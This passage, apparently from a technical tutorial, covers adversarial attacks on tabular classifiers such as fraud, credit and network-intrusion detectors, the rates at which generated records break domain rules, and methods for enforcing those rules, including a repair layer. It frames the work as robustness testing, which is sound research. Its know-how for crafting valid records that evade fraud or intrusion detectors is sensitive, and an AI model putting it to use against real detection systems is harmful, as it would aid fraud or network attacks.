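4. The discriminator receives the record in the generator's scale and returns its probability. The target classifier receives it in its own scale, which may be different, and returns a prediction.
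5. The program computes the loss and works out how it would respond to a small change in each of the generator's parameters. It then adjusts those parameters and leaves the classifier's alone. The discriminator gets a separate update, which trains it to tell real records from altered ones.

The last step works only if the classifier's output changes smoothly with its input. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked three neural networks, which meet this condition. A decision tree's output jumps between fixed values, which doesn't show how to adjust the generator, so an attacker would first need a smooth substitute model like the one Xiao and colleagues trained.

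None of these steps depends on whether the record is possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues also removed one indirect safeguard when they dropped TableGAN's label-predicting network from the attack version.

### How often ordinary generators break the rules

The most detailed published violation rates come from the 2024 study by Stoian and colleagues. It tested the same four generators and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of the dependencies between columns. All five produced new records from scratch and had not been trained to fool a classifier, so the rates exclude any effect of that training.

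The table gives the share of generated records, in per cent, that broke at least one rule, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Rules | Columns in rules | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (web addresses) | 8 | 24 of 64 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| WiDS (intensive-care patients) | 31 | 62 of 109 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 78.2 |
| LCLD (loans) | 4 | 5 of 29 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
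| Heloc (credit lines) | 7 | 10 of 24 | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 55.5 | 47.3 |
| FSP (faults in steel plates) | 4 | 7 of 28 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| News (online articles) | 5 | 9 of 60 | 45.6 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 44.8 |

According to the paper's introduction, five generators exceeded 95% on WiDS, but GOGGLE stayed at 78.2%. Some rates varied a lot between runs. For example, WGAN's 57.0% on Heloc has a spread of 13 percentage points.

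The number of rules explains part of the difference between datasets, because a record fails if it breaks even one. If a generator broke each rule in 2% of its records, and the violations were independent, 8 rules would give a violation rate of $1-0.98^8\approx15\%$ and 31 rules would give 47%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LCLD and FSP have four rules each, yet TVAE's violation rate was 3.9% on one and 66.4% on the other.

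Stoian and colleagues therefore report two finer measures. Constraint violation coverage is the share of rules that at least one generated record breaks. Samplewise coverage is the share of rules that a single record breaks, averaged over all records. In a made-up example, two generators each produce 100 bank records that should satisfy three rules: average ≤ largest, smallest ≤ average, and 0 ≤ smallest. Generator A makes 60 records whose average payment exceeds the largest by one cent. Generator B makes 20 records like (−300, −200, −100), which break all three rules by 100 euros each.

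| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of rules ever broken | 33% | 100% |
| Average share of rules broken per record | 20% | 20% |
| Sum of all violations | 0.60 euros | 6,000 euros |

None of the three published measures reflects the size of a violation. This is defensible, since an account whose average is one cent too high is just as impossible as one with negative payments. But a tester who wants to know how far the generator is from producing valid records should also report the sizes, which the penalty functions already provide. By violation rate alone, generator A looks three times worse than B, although one-cent corrections would fix all of A's records.

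On WiDS, four generators broke every one of the 31 rules at least once, and an average record broke between three and seven of them. Fixing a few troublesome rules would not have helped much. On URL, by contrast, all of TVAE's violations came from a single rule. (WGAN's published coverage on URL, 11.1%, must be a mistake. It repeats the violation rate, and even one broken rule out of eight would be 12.5%.)

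WGAN's 100% on LCLD looks less severe by these measures. Every record broke at least one of the four rules, so the samplewise average was at least 25%. The highest samplewise average in the study was 29.8%, so WGAN's loan records broke at most about 1.2 rules each on average.

### Why likeness to real data is not enough

A perfect copy of the real distribution would contain no impossible records, but Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025) point out in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* that generated data often only approximates that distribution. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* that generated network traffic can look realistic and still be functionally impossible.

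The generator's records can break the rules because a discriminator's output usually changes gradually between similar records, even where a rule sets a sharp limit. If many real records lie right beside that limit, the discriminator will tend to give records just past it a high probability of being real too. The generator's loss is also an average over a batch, so a few impossible records among many good ones raise it only slightly.

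Real records often lie close to a rule's limit. Stoian and colleagues took one rule from each of three datasets and counted the real records in a narrow band around the rule's limit, about 1% of the columns' ranges wide. In WiDS, 60.1% of patients were in the band for the rule that maximum haemoglobin can't be below minimum haemoglobin, probably because many patients had only one measurement, which makes the two values equal. The share was 85.7% for a rule about overdue accounts in Heloc and 68.4% for a rule about the coordinates of steel faults in FSP.

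When the true maximum and minimum are equal, a small random error in either one makes the maximum smaller than the minimum about half the time. The ordinary generators failed to reproduce the crowding. On FSP, 16.9% of their records were in the band on average, compared with 68.4% of real records.

This helps explain why the clinical data were so much harder than the web addresses. WiDS has nearly four times as many rules, and at least one leaves almost no room for error in most patients' records. Many web address rules leave more room. For example, a hostname can't be longer than the full address, but the address usually also contains "https://", so an error of a few characters usually doesn't break the rule. Stoian and colleagues didn't measure crowding for the web address rules, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

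### Equalities, scaling and rounding

Exact equalities are harder to satisfy. Suppose total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and a generator produces all three as continuous numbers. The probability that they add up exactly is zero, and although more training can shrink the error, it can't make the sum exact. If the error in the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 euros, only about 0.4% of records come within half a euro.

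An equality of this kind would affect every generator with continuous outputs, so it can't explain WGAN's 100% rate on LCLD, where the other four generators had rates between 3.9% and 13.1%.

Scaling also makes inequalities easy to break. WGAN and TableGAN rescale each continuous column by its own minimum and maximum. Suppose that across all accounts, the largest payment ranges from 0 to 20,000 euros and the average payment from 0 to 2,000. For an account with a largest payment of 50 euros and an average of 45, the scaled values are 0.0025 and 0.0225. The generator has to learn that ten times the first number must be at least the second. If it outputs 0.0020 instead of 0.0025, an error too small to notice in most columns, the largest payment drops to 40 euros, below the average.

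CTGAN and TVAE represent a continuous value as one of several clusters plus a position within it. If payments cluster around 50 and 1,000 euros, choosing the wrong cluster for the average payment shifts it by about 950 euros. These generators can therefore make large errors even when they place values accurately within each cluster.

If $a\le b$ and a program rounds both values to whole numbers in the same way, the rounded values still satisfy the rule. Rounding can break rules that involve sums, products or strict inequalities, and it can break even a simple comparison if the program rounds only one of the columns. For example, a largest payment of 48.3 euros and an average of 48.2 satisfy the rule that the average can't exceed the largest payment, but if the software stores the largest payment in whole euros, it becomes 48 and the rule fails. On five of the six datasets in the 2024 study,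 the rules involve two columns or fewer on average, so rounding is unlikely to be the main cause of those violations.

### What the adversarial term adds

Training a generator to attack a classifier gives its output a new reason to differ from the real data. The classifier learns from real records, so nothing in its training fixes its answers in regions where there are none, and mistakes there can be easy to find. Invalid records lie in these regions. Hu and Tan treat this as an advantage, arguing that a generator has ample opportunity to fool a detector if it moves its output far from the detector's training data.

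The discriminator is supposed to counteract this, but in the loss as Dyrmishi and colleagues print it for GANs, its influence has a ceiling. Suppose the discriminator is perfect and gives every impossible record a probability of zero. The generative term is then $\log(1-0)=0$, which is only 0.69 worse than for a record with a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy and $\alpha=1$, the generator makes up this loss by halving the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It can halve that probability again and again, and each time it gains another 0.69. A larger $\alpha$ makes the trade even more attractive. (WGAN's generative term has no such ceiling, because its discriminator gives an unbounded score.)

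A different adversarial term could weaken the incentive to keep moving away from the real data, though it wouldn't enforce any rule. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used one that stops falling as soon as the classifier prefers the attacker's label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how often their generators' records break the rules, but their attack success rates imply a minimum. Against one classifier on Heloc, repairing the records from the attack version of WGAN after generation raised the success rate from 31% to 93%. The repair layer doesn't change valid records, so every additional success must come from a record that was invalid before the repair. That means at least 62% of the records were invalid, assuming both figures come from the same trained generators.

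The ordinary WGAN had a violation rate of 57.0% on the same dataset. The two figures are close, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial term. The ordinary version builds records from noise, while the attack version starts from a real record, which is normally valid and would stay valid if left unchanged. Neither study ran the cleaner test of training the attack version with and without the adversarial term and counting the violations in both cases.

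### Richer rules and newer generators

In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) tested the same five generators on lists of rules that also include conditional ones. In their house-price data, for example, a house in certain postcodes must cost more than $400,000. In 13 of 25 combinations of generator and dataset, more than half of the records broke a rule. On the house data, 100% of the records from each generator broke a rule.

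Enforcing only the linear rules on the house data reduced the violation rate to between 2.6% and 23.9% for four of the generators, while WGAN stayed at 100%. Most of those four generators' failures therefore came from breaking linear rules. A single exact equality among the linear rules would be enough to produce this pattern.

The 2025 results also show that we can learn little about a generator from a single violation rate. On LCLD, WGAN's rate fell from 100% a year earlier to 47.5%, while GOGGLE's rose from 13.1% to 70.4%. The two studies used different rule lists and different training runs, so it isn't clear which difference caused the changes.

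More recent designs don't necessarily address the problem. Stoian and colleagues' survey lists 35 methods for generating tables and marks only eight as addressing domain knowledge. Only one of those eight uses a diffusion model, out of seven in the survey that do so, alone or combined with another type of network. Even the marked methods can break rules often. GOGGLE is marked because it learns the relations between columns, but over 40% of its records broke at least one rule on four of the six datasets in the 2024 study.

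## Choosing how to enforce the rules

A generator that learns only from its data and its loss will keep producing some invalid records, so the tester has to enforce the rules separately. The tester can discard invalid records, penalize violations in the loss, freeze the columns that appear in rules, keep the output close to real data, or repair each record before the classifier receives it. These options differ in whether they guarantee valid records, how much computation they need, and how many possible attacks they exclude.

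### Discarding invalid records

The tester can run the checker on every generated record and throw away those that fail. This works for every kind of rule, needs no change to the generator, and leaves only valid records. The cost depends on the violation rate $v$. Each draw is valid with probability $1-v$, so the expected number of draws per valid record is

$$\frac{1}{1-v}.$$

The violation rates that Stoian and colleagues measured lead to very different costs:

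| Generator and data | Violation rate | Expected draws per valid record |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN, web addresses | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| WGAN, intensive-care patients | 98.2% | 56 |
| CTGAN, intensive-care patients | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| WGAN, loans | 100% | never finishes |

Sampling can be practical even at 1,000 draws per valid record. CTGAN took 0.26 seconds to generate 1,000 patient records, so 1,000 valid ones would take a little over four minutes. The number of draws grows quickly when several strict rules apply at once. If only 10% of records pass each rule, and the rules are independent, a valid record takes an average of 10 draws with one rule and 100,000 with five. *JANUS* (2026), which proposes a generator with the rules built in, reports similar exponential growth for CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM as the rules tighten.

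Discarding also changes the mix of records, because a generator fails more often on some kinds than on others. Suppose 60% of the patients it generates have nearly equal maximum and minimum haemoglobin, and half of these records fail because the minimum is above the maximum. If only 5% of the other records fail, the first group makes up $0.30/(0.30+0.38)\approx44\%$ of the patients after discarding, instead of 60%. Stoian and Giunchiglia plotted shifts caused by discarding and warn that these shifts can make the data less useful for training a model.

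*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) found a similar trade-off. It compared discarding invalid designs with two methods that train a generator on examples of them. Discarding left fewer invalid designs, but the designs that remained often had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The filter was a trained classifier, so unlike an exact check of the rules, it could let invalid designs through.

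Discarding has a more serious drawback for an attack generator. The formula above applies when any valid record will do, but an attack requires a valid record for each original, and a GAN-based AdvDGM gives only one output per original. If it turns (50, 45, 42) into the impossible (48, 49, 42), running it again gives the same result, so the tester can only discard the record and count the attack as a failure. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, repairing such records instead tripled WGAN's success rate on Heloc.

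Even a generator with random input, like MalGAN, may fail on the same originals every time. If a generator always produces valid output for half of the accounts and never for the other half, its violation rate is 50% and the formula gives two draws per valid record. Yet even a thousand draws per account would leave half of the accounts without a valid attack.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

The penalty functions from the rule-writing stage can also go into the generator's loss:

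$$L = L_{\text{AdvDGM}} + \gamma L_{\text{rules}}$$

$L_{\text{rules}}$ is the total penalty of the altered record, and $\gamma$ is the weight on that penalty. The penalty works for conditions and products as well as linear rules, and it adds little computation.

In the previous section's example, the impossible record (48, 49, 42) had a loss of −1.67 and the realistic record (57, 48, 42) had a loss of −1.36. The impossible record's average exceeds its largest payment by one euro, or 0.01 after rescaling, so the penalty adds $0.01\gamma$ to its loss. The realistic record has the lower total loss only if $\gamma$ is larger than about 31.

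A weight that works for this pair may fail on another. Suppose that on another account, raising the average one more euro above the largest payment lowers the rest of the loss by 0.5 but adds only 0.4 in penalty. The generator can then reduce its total loss by breaking the rule further. A higher weight would prevent this, but small violations would remain, because the penalty for exceeding a limit by one cent is tiny and a network trained to produce values exactly at the limit will sometimes slightly exceed it. The penalty also applies only during training, so nothing corrects the generator's output for a new account. Stoian and colleagues note that such penalties don't guarantee that the output satisfies the rules.

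Raising $\gamma$ also weakens the attack. A generator can bring the penalty to zero by leaving every record unchanged, since the original records are valid, but then the classifier makes only the mistakes it already made. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on $\alpha$, the weight of the adversarial term, and the tester has to find it by trial and error.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, measured how a penalty affects an attack's success, although they penalized the size of the changes, not rule violations. They attacked a neural network that predicts income from 12 columns of census data. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, the success rate fell from 51% to 29% and the total change per record fell from 4.45 to 2.55. The number of altered columns barely fell, from 4.66 to 4.55, so the penalty made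 the changes smaller but rarely reduced any of them to zero. A penalty on rule violations would probably also shrink the violations but rarely eliminate them, and a record with even a small violation still breaks the rules.

For this reason, some designs combine a penalty with another method. The survey by Stoian and colleagues describes CuTS, a generator that adds a penalty for broken rules and then discards any records that are still invalid. The penalty reduces the number of draws needed, and discarding guarantees that the remaining records follow the rules. CuTS handles only columns with a fixed set of values.

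### Freezing columns

A generator can also copy some columns unchanged from the original record. If it alters only columns that no rule links to others, and keeps each of them within its permitted range and type, a valid record is guaranteed to stay valid because the values in the linking rules don't change. This works for any kind of rule and requires almost no extra computation.

However, the generator can't try any attack that changes the frozen columns. Freezing would leave 51 of 60 columns free in the news data that Stoian and colleagues used, but only 47 of 109 in their clinical data. It would leave none free in the bank record. These counts don't show how much the classifier relies on the frozen columns. If the classifier's weaknesses are in those columns, the attack will fail and the classifier will look more robust than it is.

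A less drastic version freezes only one side of a rule. Raising the largest payment can't break the rule that the average must not exceed it, so the generator could raise that column and freeze the other two. It could then produce (57, 45, 42), which the fraudster can reach by making one new payment of 57 euros and four of 42. It still couldn't produce (57, 48, 42), which the fraudster can reach with a single payment.

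Freezing a column that the attacker can't change, such as a date of birth, rules out no feasible attacks and makes sense whichever other method the tester uses.

### Staying close to real data: attacks through a latent code

Another approach is to write no rules and instead try to keep each altered record statistically similar to the real ones. Researchers call such attacks "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of the feature space where real records lie.

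He and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns each record into a latent code $z$ of 8 or 16 numbers for the decoder to rebuild. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, and adds a classification term that separates the classes. The attack then changes the code instead of the record. It looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

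$$\lambda\max\Big(f_y(\tilde{x})-\max_{i\neq y}f_i(\tilde{x})+\kappa,\ 0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the record decoded from $z+\delta$ and $f_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. With $\kappa=0$, as in the experiments, the first term drops to zero once some other class scores at least as high as the true class $y$. The second keeps the change to the code small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike an AdvDGM, this attack runs a separate search of up to 300 steps for every record.

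They tested it on six datasets and three classifiers: an ordinary neural network, a soft decision tree (whose branches give smooth probabilities) and a transformer for tabular data. The baselines were FGSM (a one-step attack), PGD, and two attacks on latent codes that they adapted from work on images. The table gives results, in percentages, for their attack and PGD against the ordinary neural network. An outlier is a record whose code lies unusually far from the codes of the training data, and the combined score is the success rate multiplied by the share of records that are not outliers.

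| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | PGD: combined | Latent attack: success | Latent attack: outliers | Latent attack: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German (credit) | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity (prices) | 62.6 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
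| PenDigits (handwriting) | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

The latent attack has the higher combined score on five datasets, though its lead on PenDigits is less than one point. It fails on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, too few to train the autoencoder well. The decoder restores only 74% of categorical values correctly, so about three of an average record's 11 categorical columns are wrong before the attack changes anything. These could include an applicant's immutable columns.

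The outlier rates should be read with some caution because the test measures distance in the latent space, where this attack is designed to keep its changes small and PGD is not. The printed formula also compares the distance with a threshold meant for its square. With a code of 16 numbers, the threshold should be about 5.1, but the formula gives 26.3. If the experiments used the printed version, the test missed many outliers.

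The combined score also multiplies the share of altered records that fool the classifier by the share that aren't outliers, instead of counting the records that meet both conditions. If 50 of 100 altered records fool the classifier and 50 are outliers, the score is 25%. The actual share that meets both conditions could be anywhere from 0%, if all the records that fool the classifier are outliers, to 50%, if none are.

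The decoder used by He and colleagues always picks exactly one category per categorical column, but it doesn't enforce rules between columns, and they don't count rule violations. They could have checked some rules, because their phishing data come from the same source as the web address data for which Stoian and colleagues had written eight rules in 2024.

### Staying close to real data: NetDiffuser

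NetDiffuser, the attack by Kumar and colleagues that groups columns by correlation, uses a diffusion model to stay close to real network traffic. It adds noise to the record of a real flow and removes the noise step by step. Between these steps, it changes the selected columns slightly to increase the classifier's error. The next denoising step moves the record back towards the patterns of real traffic.

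The tests covered three public datasets (UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019) and four neural networks. The baselines were FGSM, PGD and a related iterative attack, ACG. None of them accounts for rules between columns, so the tests don't show how NetDiffuser compares with an attack that does.

Kumar and colleagues report a success rate up to 29.93% higher than the baselines. This figure matches a percentage-point difference between NetDiffuser and FGSM for one network on CICDDoS2019. They measure success as the relative drop in the classifier's accuracy after a separate detector, MANDA, has filtered the traffic.

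| Result for that network | NetDiffuser | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.82% | 99.82% |
| Accuracy after the attack, before the filter | 97.39% | 66.04% |
| Accuracy after the filter | 64.37% | 94.25% |
| Reported success rate | 35.51% | 5.58% |

Before the filter, NetDiffuser hardly affected the classifier, whose accuracy was 97.39%. Accuracy fell to 64.37% after filtering, so the filter must have removed a large share of the flows that the classifier labelled correctly. Most of the reported success in this case therefore comes from the filter. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the detector's failure to recognise the altered flows, but a detector that let every flow through would have left accuracy unchanged. NetDiffuser's advantage over ordinary attacks also varies widely. On CICIDS2017, for one of the networks, its success rate with ACG was 18.51%,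 compared with 18.38% for ordinary ACG.

There is better evidence that the altered flows resemble real ones. On UNSW-NB15, a second detector called Artifact had an AUC of 0.9985 against FGSM. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random altered flow as more suspicious than a random real one. Artifact's AUC fell to 0.5021, about the same as guessing, against NetDiffuser's version of the same attack. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another, fell from 0.152 to 0.019. But producing 2,000 altered records took between 29 seconds and 23 minutes, depending on the dataset and the attack inside NetDiffuser.

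Kumar and colleagues don't count rule violations either. They state that the unselected columns stay unaltered, but the printed algorithm adds noise to the whole record and then denoises it, with no step that copies those columns back from the original. If the software follows the printed algorithm, NetDiffuser doesn't guarantee that those columns stay the same, which freezing them can do.

### Ordinary records that break rules, and valid outliers

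Closeness to the data and validity can come apart in both directions. Suppose that across a bank's accounts, the largest payment has a mean of 60 euros and a standard deviation of 20, the average payment has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 18, and the correlation between them is $r=0.9$. An outlier test similar to the one by He and colleagues, but applied directly to these two columns, computes

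$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2rz_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each column's distance from its mean in standard deviations. For two normally distributed columns, only 5% of records have a $D^2$ above 5.99.

The impossible record (48, 49, 42) has $z_1=-0.60$ and $z_2=-0.17$, so $D^2\approx1.1$. It passes the test easily because both values are common, as are accounts where the two are close together.

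The record (200, 60, 42) has $z_1=7$ and $z_2=0.44$, so $D^2\approx229$, which makes it an extreme outlier. Yet it meets every rule, and the fraudster could produce it with one payment of 200 euros and six that average about 44. A bank that screens for unusual accounts might catch this attack, but one that relies only on the classifier might not.

A tester should therefore require generated records to stay close to the data when the real system has such a screen, and should check the rules whether or not it does. A generator that stays close to the data may still need one of the other methods to make its records valid.

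### Repairing the output

A repair layer changes values only where the rules require it. For linear inequalities that don't contradict each other, Stoian and colleagues proved that the repaired output always meets the rules, and their experiments found no violations in any dataset or run. Because valid records pass through unchanged, the layer doesn't rule out any valid attack. It also turns an invalid output into another attempt on the same account, whereas discarding the output would lose that attempt.

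The layer adds little time to sampling. For 1,000 records, it added at most 0.03 seconds in 29 of 30 combinations of generator and dataset, and 0.27 seconds in the other. The number of derived rules it needs can grow exponentially when many rules share columns, but this didn't happen in the tests. Training with the layer can take noticeably longer. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the attack version of WGAN took 4.7 times as long to train on the clinical data, although TableGAN took no longer. A tester who can't retrain the generator can still add the layer at sampling.

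Repair also changes the distances between related columns. If the layer lowers the average in (48, 49, 42) just enough to satisfy average ≤ largest, the record becomes (48, 48, 42). This meets the simple list of rules, but no account could have it, because an average equals the largest value only when all the values are the same. Many repaired records can end up exactly on a limit in this way.

*Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) measured the effect with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1. CTGAN and TVAE with a repair layer produced only valid records, but their distributions of margins between related columns differed from the real ones by 0.35 to 0.67. The paper's own method reduced the difference to between 0.04 and 0.10.

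That method trains the generator in different coordinates, chosen so that every output converts to a valid record. For the bank record, the coordinates could be the smallest payment, the gap between the smallest and the average, and the gap between the average and the largest. The original (50, 45, 42) becomes 42, 3 and 5. If the generator can output only positive numbers, it can't produce an average above the largest payment.

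Changing the coordinates works less well when real values are often exactly equal, because strictly positive gaps can't reproduce exact equality. On the six datasets that Stoian and colleagues used, changing the coordinates for every rule did worse than repair on all but the steel-fault data. A hybrid that chooses between the two methods for each rule did better than repair on three datasets and equally well on the other three. These tests covered ordinary generation, so they don't show which method produces stronger attacks.

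### Matching the method to the situation

Whichever method the tester chooses, the checker should still run on the final, rounded records.

| Method | Guarantees valid records? | Main cost | Attacks it loses | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records | Yes, for any rule | More draws, up to 1,000 per valid record at a 99.9% violation rate | Every original whose only output is invalid | Generators that start from noise and have low violation rates |
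| Add a penalty | No | Tuning the weight | Attacks that the penalty outweighs | Conditions and products that a repair layer can't handle, together with a final check |
| Freeze columns | Yes, if no rule links the free columns to others | Almost none | Any that change the frozen columns | Columns the attacker can't change, or tables with few linked columns |
| Stay close to the data | No | Training a second model, and often slow sampling | Valid outliers | Systems that screen for unusual records, together with another method for the rules |
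| Repair the output | Yes, for linear inequalities that don't conflict | Up to 4.7 times the training time, and little at sampling | None in principle, but many results lie on a limit | Attack generators with one output per record and many linked columns |
| Change the coordinates | Yes, where suitable coordinates exist | Designing the coordinates | Records with exactly equal values | Rules where the size of the gap between columns matters |

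## The repair layer for linear rules, step by step

Stoian and colleagues introduced the repair layer in 2024 under the name "constraint layer". In their 2025 survey, Stoian and colleagues describe it as the first method that constrains a deep generative model and guarantees that its output meets the rules. The rules must be linear inequalities,

$$\sum_k w_k x_k + b \ge 0,$$

where $x_k$ is the value in column $k$, and the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ are fixed numbers. In the rule that the average payment can't exceed the largest, for example, the largest payment has weight 1, the average has weight −1, and $b$ is 0. The layer repairs only continuous columns and passes categories through unchanged.

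The tester supplies the rules and an order for the columns. A program derives some extra rules from these rules once, before any records are repaired. The layer then goes through each generated record column by column, in the chosen order, and changes a value only if it conflicts with the rules, given the columns already processed.

### Deriving the extra rules

A layer that repairs one column at a time needs more than the written rules. Suppose it repairs the largest payment first, then the average, then the smallest, and the generator outputs a largest payment of −5 euros. None of the bank's rules (largest ≥ average ≥ smallest ≥ 0) is about the largest payment alone, so the layer would leave the −5 unchanged. The average and the smallest payment would then have to be −5 or less, but the smallest payment can't be negative, so it would have no valid value.

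The solution is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Fourier. It removes the columns one at a time, starting with the last. Each rule that contains the column sets either a lower or an upper bound on it. To remove the column, the program replaces these rules with new ones, which require every lower bound to be no greater than every upper bound. For the bank record:

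1. The smallest payment must be at least 0 and at most the average. Removing it gives the rule 0 ≤ average.
2. The average must now be at least 0 and at most the largest payment. Removing it gives 0 ≤ largest.

The layer can now raise the −5 to 0 at the start, which leaves room for the other two columns.

If the order is smallest, average, largest, the program removes the largest payment first. This column has a lower bound, the average, but no upper bound to combine it with. After that removal, the average also has no upper bound, so elimination produces no new rules.

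The method also works when the weights differ. Suppose the fraudster adds one payment to the three-payment account. Two of the four payments are then the largest and the smallest, and the other two lie somewhere between them, so

$$\frac{\text{largest}+3\times\text{smallest}}{4}\ \le\ \text{average}\ \le\ \frac{3\times\text{largest}+\text{smallest}}{4}.$$

Removing the average leaves largest + 3 × smallest ≤ 3 × largest + smallest, which simplifies to smallest ≤ largest. This rule wasn't on the list, but it follows from the rules that were.

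If the rules contradict each other, removing every column leaves a false inequality, such as 5 ≤ 3. The program can therefore detect the contradiction before training starts, even without a real record to test the rules on.

### Clamping each column

For each column $i$, the layer computes the highest lower bound $lb_i$ and the lowest upper bound $ub_i$, using the repaired values of the earlier columns. It then sets

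$$\hat{x}_i=\min(\max(\tilde{x}_i,\ lb_i),\ ub_i),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the generator's value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the repaired one. This is called clamping: a value between the bounds stays the same, and a value outside them moves to the nearer bound.

Suppose the generator turns the fraudster's record (50, 45, 42) into (40, 55, 60), which has all three columns in the wrong order of size. With the largest payment first, the repair goes as follows:

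1. The largest payment must be at least 0. It stays at 40.
2. The average must be between 0 and 40. It drops from 55 to 40.
3. The smallest payment must be between 0 and 40. It drops from 60 to 40.

The result is (40, 40, 40). If the layer processes the smallest payment first, it keeps the 60 and raises the average and the largest payment to 60, giving (60, 60, 60).

### Why the repaired record meets every rule

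Stoian and colleagues prove that the layer's output always meets the rules, whatever the generator produces and whatever the order, as long as the rules don't contradict each other.

The proof relies on the derived rules. When the layer reaches a column, each pair of a lower and an upper bound corresponds to a derived rule about earlier columns, which the layer has already made those columns satisfy. No lower bound therefore exceeds an upper bound, so there is always a permitted value. Each written rule holds once the layer clamps the last of the rule's columns in the chosen order, and it continues to hold because the layer never changes an earlier column.

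The repair layer leaves a valid record unchanged. The derived rules follow from the written ones, so a valid record satisfies them too, and each of its values already lies within its bounds.

The third result is about how far the layer moves an invalid record. Stoian and colleagues call a repair optimal if no other valid record is at least as close to the generator's output in every column, which means that no column could move less without another moving more. They prove that the layer's repairs are optimal if the rules contain no strict inequalities. In Stoian and Giunchiglia's version, which makes the role of the column order explicit, each column moves as little as possible given the repaired values of the earlier columns.

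### What "minimal change" means

The layer often gives a different result from the Euclidean projection, which is the valid record nearest to the generator's output in L2 distance. The blog post *2a. From Deep Generative Models (DGMs) to Constrained Deep Generative Models (C-DGMs)* describes the correction as "always minimal", so that the repaired record stays as close as possible to the generator's output, but this is true only column by column.

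For (40, 55, 60), the projection replaces each value with the mean of the three, about 51.7. The table compares it with three orders.

| Repair | Result | L2 distance from the generator's output | L2 distance from the original (50, 45, 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (40, 55, 60) | 0 | 22.9 |
| Largest first | (40, 40, 40) | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| Average first | (55, 55, 55) | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Smallest first | (60, 60, 60) | 20.6 | 25.5 |
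| Euclidean projection | (51.7, 51.7, 51.7) | 14.7 | 11.9 |

All four repairs are optimal by the definition of Stoian and colleagues. Largest first leaves the largest payment unchanged and moves the other two columns by 15 and 20 euros. The projection moves the largest payment by about 11.7 euros and the other two columns by about 3.3 and 8.3.

### Distance from the original record

An attack's perturbation budget limits the distance from the original record, not from the generator's output. Suppose the budget is 24. The generator's output is 22.9 from the original, but repairing the smallest payment first increases that distance to 25.5, which exceeds the budget.

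Euclidean projection can't cause this problem if the original record is valid. The records that meet a list of linear inequalities form a convex set, which means that every record on the straight line between two valid records is also valid. Let $x$ be the original record, $\tilde{x}$ the generator's output and $p$ the projection. If the angle at $p$ between the directions to $x$ and to $\tilde{x}$ were less than 90 degrees, a small step from $p$ towards $x$ would bring us closer to $\tilde{x}$. That step would lead to another valid record, so $p$ wouldn't have been the nearest one. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and it follows that

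$$\|x-\tilde{x}\|^2\ \ge\ \|x-p\|^2+\|p-\tilde{x}\|^2.$$

So the projection is always at least as close to the original as the generator's output was. In the example, the left-hand side is 524 and the right-hand side is about 357.

Clamping in order stops at a valid record that may not be the nearest one, so the angle can be less than 90 degrees. This happens at (60, 60, 60), where the repair moves the record away from the original. But repairing the largest payment first gives a distance of 11.4 from the original, slightly less than the projection's 11.9. The projection only guarantees that this distance won't increase.

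This guarantee also depends on using the same scale for the projection and the budget. If the budget applies to columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a projection computed in euros can still increase the distance. A projection also requires solving a small optimisation problem for each record, while the layer needs only one pass through the columns. Whichever method they use, testers should measure the distance from the original again after the repair unless this guarantee holds.

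### Strict inequalities

A strict rule such as smallest > 5 has no nearest permitted value, because 5.01 is closer to the bound than 5.1, 5.001 is closer still, and so on. The layer therefore moves a value that breaks the rule to the bound plus a small number $\epsilon$. Stoian and colleagues prove that a small enough $\epsilon$ brings the repaired record as close as desired to the best repair for the non-strict version of the rules.

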